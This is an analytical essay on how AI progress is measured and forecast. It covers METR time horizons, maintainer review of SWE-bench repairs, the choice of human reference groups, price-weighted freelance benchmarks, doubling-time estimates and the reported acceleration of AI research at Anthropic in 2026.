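A METR note of March 2026, cited in METR's progress report, similarly found that many solutions to SWE-bench, the set of software repairs, passed the tests but were not good enough for maintainers to merge. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of these solutions for poor code quality and breaches of convention.

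A rejection rate like that would drastically shorten a time horizon. Suppose maintainers rejected half of all passing solutions, whatever the length of the task. Even a system that passed every test would then produce acceptable work only half the time, and any less reliable system would have no 50% horizon. In practice, maintainers probably reject fewer solutions to short tasks, so the horizon would be shorter but not zero.

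The horizon for acceptable work could still grow faster than METR's published horizon if AI systems learn to write cleaner code, because maintainers would then accept a larger share of the solutions that pass tests. It could grow more slowly if developers train AI systems mainly on automatic tests, which could lower that share.

Rejected work may still be useful. In the experiment with METR's own program, maintainers scored a repair 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. A repair that scores 0.25 fails a strict standard but may take only a few minutes to fix. People unfamiliar with the program sometimes fail that standard too. One contractor got 0.25 for a repair that took nearly two hours.

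### Whose two hours?

In the same experiment, outside contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The table shows three of the repairs. The last column gives the highest average grade among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

| Repair | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade | Best AI average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that failed to save a chart | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.88 |
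| Correct the weights in a resampling calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The three models never fully succeeded in about 30 runs, although the comments should have been easy for AI going by the maintainers' times. The contractor's hour and a half was a better guide to how hard the models would find them.

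The contractors and the AI systems struggled for different reasons, though. Contractors often had to look up the tools and techniques the program used. The AI systems didn't need to, but they had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The systems' results may therefore match contractors' times only on some kinds of work, and a handful of repairs is too few to tell which kinds.

The difference matters most to an employer whose staff already know the work. If an AI system makes the five-minute repair correctly half the time, and a maintainer spends 3.5 minutes checking each attempt, each correct repair takes an average of seven minutes of the maintainer's time. The maintainer could do it faster by hand, though an outsider would need well over an hour. Simple repairs take less time to check than the average repair, so the real gap may be smaller.

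The choice of people can also change the apparent speed of progress. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long its repairs would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. For repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, METR assumed a typical length of 4 minutes, but its contractors averaged 33 minutes. For repairs estimated at one to four hours, METR assumed 2 hours, and its contractors took about 2.2 hours.

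These estimates put the short repairs at very short times, so they give the weaker models very short horizons. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose by a factor of about 60 on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.8 to 51 minutes, but only by a factor of 6 on METR's own tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, and 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. METR timed contractors on only six of the SWE-bench repairs, so it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the time estimates. But a change in the reference group evidently doesn't have to multiply every horizon by the same factor.

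### Horizons in other fields

On METR's original tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded, but human time may not predict success as well in other domains. In a 2025 study of other domains, METR found little relation between a video's length and the difficulty of questions about it. A question about one scene isn't necessarily harder because the video is long. A time horizon has little meaning in a domain where length and difficulty are barely related.

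Most of the domains showed exponential growth similar to that in software, but started from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

A field where the horizon is shorter than in software but grows at a similar rate trails software by a roughly constant delay. If its horizon is a hundredth of the software horizon, it is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in a little over two years with a doubling time of four months, or in almost four years with a doubling time of seven months. This assumes that the growth rates stay equal, which is less certain for fields where answers are hard to check.

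Horizons also vary widely within software. Cotra points out that AI systems have written a browser and a C compiler and moved a very large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the systems' measured horizons would suggest. The jobs were very well specified, with plenty of ways to check whether each part worked.

Data from everyday work inside AI companies, however, suggest that METR-style time horizons overstate how well models do real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with METR-style horizons that Naam derived from models' scores on the Epoch index. At 80% reliability,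 the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of that gap may come from the reference group. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own employees take, the difference between insiders and outsiders could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8. The conversion from index points to hours is also unreliable for the newest models. But a constant difference between insiders and outsiders wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company aren't conclusive, but evidence of this kind could overturn METR's finding that trends are similar on tidy and messy tasks.

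### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues' new suite came with tasks in which success depends on judgment. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

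Both results concern abilities that matter for automating AI research, where choosing what to work on is a large part of the job. They suggest that a model may be able to complete a week-long programming task but be little help in choosing which task to spend the week on. To interpret the result for evaluation design, we would also need to know how many proposals from human researchers METR's staff would find useful, since most people's first ideas aren't useful either.

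AI systems are improving at these tasks too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model could presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff. Two verbal ratings show progress but don't give a growth rate, and nobody knows how many more improvements of that size it would take to produce a useful evaluation. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

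### Witkin's case against the METR graph

Besides objecting that the tasks are unrealistic, Witkin argues that METR measured human time so poorly that no one can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. METR did not comment before his article appeared, but its paper and website address most of his points.

Witkin first objects to the choice of people. METR recruited about 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. The horizon study used 286 successful attempts, which Witkin puts at around three per task. He considers this sample far too small and biased to support claims about how long tasks take "humans". METR replies that a horizon always depends on the skill and context of the people it timed, and that its contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their skill would make tasks look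 shorter and AI horizons too short, whereas Witkin worries that the horizons are too long.

Witkin's claim that contractors paid by the hour made more money by working slowly is true of a single task but not of their hourly earnings. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Suppose a task takes four hours on average and the rate is $100 an hour. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate times the average time, or $200. Someone who succeeds in four hours earns $600, or $150 an hour. Taking five hours raises the total to $700 but lowers the hourly pay to $140, while finishing in three hours raises the hourly pay to $167. The fastest person would get another $400. Working slowly made sense only for someone with no other paid task to start, and the same pay scheme encouraged others to give up early.

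Witkin's point about expertise is stronger. A task that took METR's contractors five hours might take a suitable specialist one hour, so a five-hour horizon could mislead an employer about whether AI can replace its engineers. METR largely agrees, saying its human times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. It defends the comparison because the AI systems also lack the context those professionals have. This makes the comparison fair for an outsider, but the hours still don't apply to an experienced employee.

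Models may also have seen some of the tasks in training. About 34% of the full HCAST set has public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in the horizon study to the original list and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. When METR left the public tasks out of its enlarged suite, most models' horizons changed little. This is reassuring, but METR removed far fewer tasks than Witkin thinks are at risk.

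The usual defence of METR's trend is that errors in human time affect every model alike and so leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that specialists might speed up long tasks much more than short ones. METR's scale would then overstate the length of long tasks, and horizons would really be growing more slowly. Such errors can be uneven, as they were in the times for SWE-bench Verified, but there the largest discrepancy was in the short tasks and made growth look faster. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found doubling times robust in other respects but could not rule out an error that grows with task length. Witkin's objection remains open, and the direction of any error is unclear.

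He is also right that METR's confidence intervals treat human times as exact. He expects the missing uncertainty to be enormous, but including it widened the intervals only slightly in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A bias shared by everyone METR recruited would matter much more.

The criticism gives good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, especially as a measure of what experienced employees do, but it doesn't show that the graph is meaningless. METR's human times predict AI success well across tasks that take people from seconds to hours, which they wouldn't do if they were mostly noise. A reader commenting on Witkin's article suggested that critics predict how much the results would change with other people or other incentives. METR or another group could then test those predictions.

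### Value in money

Money might be a better unit than time, because people pay for work they want done. SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues built in 2025, tests this idea with about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the online marketplace Upwork. The jobs paid more than $1 million in total, as Kwa and colleagues note. Each job carries its original price, so the benchmark can report how much a system would have earned.

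Earnings are a pass rate weighted by price. Suppose a benchmark contains nine small fixes at $100 each and one large job at $4,100. A system that completes only the nine fixes has a pass rate of 90% but earns $900 of the $5,000, or 18%. A system that completes only the large job has a pass rate of 10% but earns 82%. Which system ranks higher depends on whether one counts the jobs or what clients paid for them.

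The jobs are more realistic than most benchmark tasks in one respect, because clients chose them for their own purposes. Unlike ability scores, dollars can also be added up. Twice the earnings means twice the market value at the benchmark's prices, without assuming a logistic curve.

But total earnings have a maximum, so this score saturates too. One could remove the ceiling by estimating the price of a job that a system has a 50% chance of completing, much as METR does with human time. Within one kind of freelance work, the result might not differ much from a time horizon, since a ten-hour job at $100 an hour costs about $1,000. The two measures would differ more across occupations, because an hour of a lawyer's work costs more than an hour of a typist's but isn't necessarily harder for AI.

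Prices also reflect how urgent a job is, how many freelancers want it and how much the client can afford. A rushed $500 repair may be easier than a $200 one. Clients also have to be able to hand a freelance job to a stranger, so these jobs tend to need little knowledge of the organisation. Someone also has to decide whether the AI's work is acceptable, so the choice between automatic tests and human review applies here too.

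Prices are least suitable for comparisons over many years, because AI can change them. If AI systems could do a $100 repair for $1, clients would eventually stop paying $100. A benchmark could reasonably use either fixed or current prices. With fixed prices, it would still count the repair as $100 of value, which is what AI could have earned in the old market. With current prices, it would partly measure competition, so a system could do more work than its predecessor and still earn less.

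Money is a more useful measure for deciding whether to use a particular system, because it puts success, running costs and review on the same scale. In METR's original study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, but that figure leaves out failed runs and the cost of checking. If a job is worth $200, and each attempt costs $5 to run and $30 to check, a system that succeeds half the time produces an average net gain of $65 per attempt. The break-even success rate is 17.5%. If a failure that the reviewer misses does $1,000 of damage, the break-even rate is much higher, and depends on how often reviewers miss failures.

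## What these measures add to forecasts

A trend in pass rates ends at 100%, so it gives no date for anything harder than the benchmark's own items. On a measure without a maximum, a forecaster can put a date on any threshold. If the 50% time horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, it will reach H after

months = d × log₂(H / H₀)

If an index rises in a straight line, the time until it reaches a given level is the number of points remaining divided by the number gained per year.

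Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer.

| Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 26.6 months | April 2028 |
| 4 months | 15.2 months | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 13.7 months | March 2027 |

METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and the two shorter values are close to later estimates for recent models. The gap between the dates grows with the distance to the threshold. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, so the earliest and latest dates are 25 months apart instead of 13.

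### Which errors matter most

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the forecast date shifts by the same number of months for any threshold. ErnestScribbler considered an error in human times that would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of four months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. In ErnestScribbler's variations, this error was always below 10%, which would move the date of a one-month horizon by at most a month and a half.

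The choice of success threshold can matter more than either error. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about an hour, roughly a twelfth of its 50% horizon. That difference is 3.6 doublings, so a forecaster who wants month-long tasks done with 80% reliability has to add about 14 months at a doubling time of four months. If the tasks would take a month for an experienced employee rather than an outsider, the gap METR found between maintainers and contractors adds 9 to 17 months, though METR measured that gap on only a handful of repairs.

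ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, a bias that would change the doubling time itself. Suppose METR's people took the typical time on one-minute tasks but half the typical time on tasks METR timed at 16 hours, with the error growing evenly in between. METR would count 9.9 doublings from one minute to 16 hours when there were really 10.9, so the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one. If the whole error arose between one hour and 16 hours, four measured doublings would really be five, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be 3.2 months.

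Replacing the tasks has already had an effect of about this size. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original suite and Time Horizon 1.1. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.2 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported for the new suite, so most of the apparent speed-up probably came from the change of tasks.

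### How the estimated doubling time has changed

In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. That August, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. The estimated doubling time has roughly halved, but the later estimates cover shorter periods and partly different tasks.

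By November 2026, according to Faisal's account of METR's new suite, the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, was released in early September, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. If Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every four months over that period.

This check is rough because the two figures come from different suites. If the new suite lengthened horizons by 55%, as the previous change of suite did for GPT-5, the comparable figure would be 26 hours and the doubling time would be more than six months. The comparison is consistent with a four-month doubling time but doesn't rule out one close to METR's first estimate.

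### Forecasts and what followed

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that AI systems would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record then was about five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster.

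Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks than to the 12-hour figure. METR had rated 19 software tasks at more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

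Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months. The working week in Faisal's account is well short of 100 hours and close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast. If that figure is about right, the January forecast was too low but not badly calibrated, and the March revision may have been too high. Both judgements are tentative because the suites differ.

Forecasts for 2025 had tended to err in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published that year, included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter in tdko's thread pointed out in August that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon the following February was still only about an hour. Another commenter noted that the scenario also included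 a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for progress fast enough to bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over two hours.

### The projection for October 2028

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the ability scores behind the Epoch index three years forward from late 2025. The leading models' scores had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending this trend gave a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted the projected score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

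The 17 weeks in the paper's projection seem to include nights and weekends. The paper's formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Neither matches the published figure, but 11 weeks is closer. The projection is therefore better read as roughly a year of full-time human work than as four months.

Small differences in the yearly gain become large differences in the horizon, because the conversion from units to hours is exponential. The interval for the yearly gain runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units. After three years the two ends are 0.66 units apart, and the horizon at the upper end is 11 times as long as at the lower end.

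Progress has so far been faster than projected. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was 24 index points above GPT-5. A score of 4.4 would be about 42 to 51 points above GPT-5, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale. AI systems had made about half of that gain in about two fifths of the projected time, but Epoch AI changed its method that month, which could account for some of the lead.

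Ho and colleagues also tested their approach on past data. A straight line fitted to the leading models' scores up to the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date to make the test hard, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

A small error on the index can be a large error in hours. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.35 units per year before a break in 2024 and 0.69 after it. If the yearly gain had risen by that much, a forecast based on the old slope would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, and the predicted horizon would have been too short by a factor of 3.5.

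### Does a joint scale predict better than one benchmark?

Ho and colleagues compared the index with ordinary pass rates by testing how well each predicts a result outside the benchmarks, METR's time horizons. The index's ability scores had an R² of 0.85, and the log-odds of scores on GPQA Diamond's science questions had an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, a broad test of language models, had negative values, meaning they predicted worse than guessing the average horizon for every model.

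Six benchmarks predicted horizons better than the joint scale did. Each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the joint scale did, and high correlations are easier to get with few models. The joint scale's best-supported advantage is that it covers more models.

However, Ho and colleagues picked the models for fitting and testing at random, so later models could help to predict earlier ones. A forecasting test would instead fit both methods only to models released before a given date and then compare their predictions for later models. The September 2024 test used such a cutoff for the joint scale but did not compare it with single benchmarks.

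Costa's audit has some evidence on how to join tests, from six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Gaps between systems were about the same size on both tests in log-odds (a slope of 0.98) and about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro in percentages. This supports using log-odds, but the 95% interval for the log-odds slope ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer options.

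### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues look for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the ability scores of leading models, one before and one after a break whose date they estimate from the data. They count an acceleration as detected if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial scores with a known trend. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. If a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that the pace had doubled, a detection would raise that chance to only 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

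In the real scores, the break came in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just below the threshold. Epoch AI reports a similar 90% acceleration in its index from April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier, the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

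The April date is too early for reasoning models to have caused the break, but the method could have misdated it. If ability jumped by 0.14 units in September and then rose at the faster rate, the new trend line, extended backwards, would meet the old one in April.

Lewis instead attributes the acceleration to newer tests with steeper slopes. If ability rises by one unit a year, systems need 2.8 years to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only 1.4 years on one with a slope of 2. Anyone who assumed that the two benchmarks covered equal ranges of ability would think the pace of progress had doubled. The index corrects for this unless its slope estimates for the newer benchmarks were too low.

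METR's results are evidence against this explanation, because METR measured old and new models on the same tasks and still found faster growth. But METR's scale has its own irregularity. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, and the leading models crossed much of that range in 2023 and 2024. This could have made horizons grow faster for a while even if ability wasn't improving faster. Growth should then have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but Greenblatt's figures show it speeding up in 2025.

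The timing also differed between developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration in the index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Sharper tests should have affected both companies' models at about the same time, since they take largely the same benchmarks. A shift towards tests that suited OpenAI's models could still have contributed to the 2024 acceleration.

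The acceleration was therefore probably real, at least on tasks in programming and mathematics, but its size is less certain. If the index and the logarithm of the time horizon track the same ability, they should have accelerated by similar amounts, but 90% is much more than 40%. Noise or changes in the tests may explain some of the difference.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The same question came up again in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and studying internal data. Much of the published argument relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes results from unreleased models.

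According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

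The factor fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The mix of tests may also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's.

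Critics and supporters of the estimate disagree about whether the chart shows a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

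These readings lead to very different forecasts. METR's trend is about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15 and dprkay's new rate at about 25. At roughly five points per doubling, a year of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 56 on METR's trend, 32 at dprkay's new rate and 8 at the earlier rate. Points on Anthropic's index may not convert to hours at the same rate as points on Epoch AI's, so the contrast between these forecasts is more informative than the individual figures.

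Forecasts also depend on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If better AI speeds up research, which then produces still better AI, the pace could keep increasing. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that the change in late 2025 came from Anthropic making the same one-off gain from training reasoning models that OpenAI had made a year earlier. In that case, Anthropic's progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

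Both explanations predict a steeper line after late 2025, so the index data can't be used to tell them apart. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR chose between the two.

### Faster than exponential growth

If the horizon's doubling time stays constant, the horizon will be finite on every future date. If AI systems can one day complete tasks of any length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

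One reason to expect this, according to Todd, is that a system that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks should be able to use the same skills on tasks of several months. The next doubling would then require less new ability than the one before. In METR's equation, the success rate would fall less and less as tasks got longer. Once it stayed above 50% at every length, the horizon would be infinite, even if the system still failed some tasks of every length.

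Suppose the first doubling from 12 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

months = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 40 months, however large n becomes. The table compares this pattern with a constant doubling time and with doublings that each take 10% longer.

| Horizon | Doublings get 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Doublings get 10% shorter |
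|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 17 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| One work year | 41 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| Ten work years | 71 months | 43 months | 27 months |
| Any length | never | never | 40 months |

The choice of curve affects the forecast for one work month less than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time does. But for ten work years, the choice of curve changes the forecast wait from just over two years to almost six.

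Past results give little help with this choice. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's results, which match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A shrinking doubling time is also hard to tell from a single acceleration in 2024, since both produce slower growth early on and faster growth later.

A fixed success rate may also hide some of the growth, since people become less reliable on longer tasks too. One participant in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI with people at each task length and estimates that AI reaches human level in early 2026, or in late 2026 against a stronger human group. These dates are probably too early, because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to abandon long tasks.

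Cotra suggests that task length may stop being a useful unit for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a team can divide up a month-long project and almost has to divide up a years-long one. If most year-long projects consist of shorter tasks, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Its measured time horizon could then rise sharply without much improvement in its underlying ability.

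She doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require that understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project would count as long only if adding people could not speed it up.

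### Gaps in the data behind the trends

A plain extrapolation also assumes that the causes of progress will continue. If growth in computing power slowed, a forecaster would want to know how much of the trend depended on it. Ho and colleagues estimated this by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with much the same methods. They used the equation

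C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is ability, F is the computing power used in training, k is the gain from more computing power, and b represents the quality of the training methods. Better methods alone raised b by about 0.3 units a year, just over half the total yearly gain of 0.55. If computing power stopped growing and better methods continued at that rate, the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about 4 months to 7.5. But the estimates of k differed so much between the three families that the yearly gain from methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units. That corresponds to a doubling time of anywhere from 4.5 to 23 months.

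Little public data exists for checking such estimates against time horizons. In Costa's audit of 62 selected systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

Companies choose whether to disclose these values, so the missing ones aren't random. A line fitted to the seven complete cases would mostly describe older closed models, and it wouldn't show whether computing power, methods or data had caused the improvement.

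The horizon data also come mostly from one organisation, METR, whose Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in the audit's records. Costa calculates that the results were as concentrated as if fewer than two organisations had contributed equally. Because METR's estimates share tasks and methods, comparing them with one another can't reveal an error they all share.

Forecasters will also need more overlap in the systems measured on successive tests. With the seven systems measured on both of METR's first two suites, an analyst could reliably detect a change in doubling time only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared systems, if the noise and the spread of abilities stayed the same.
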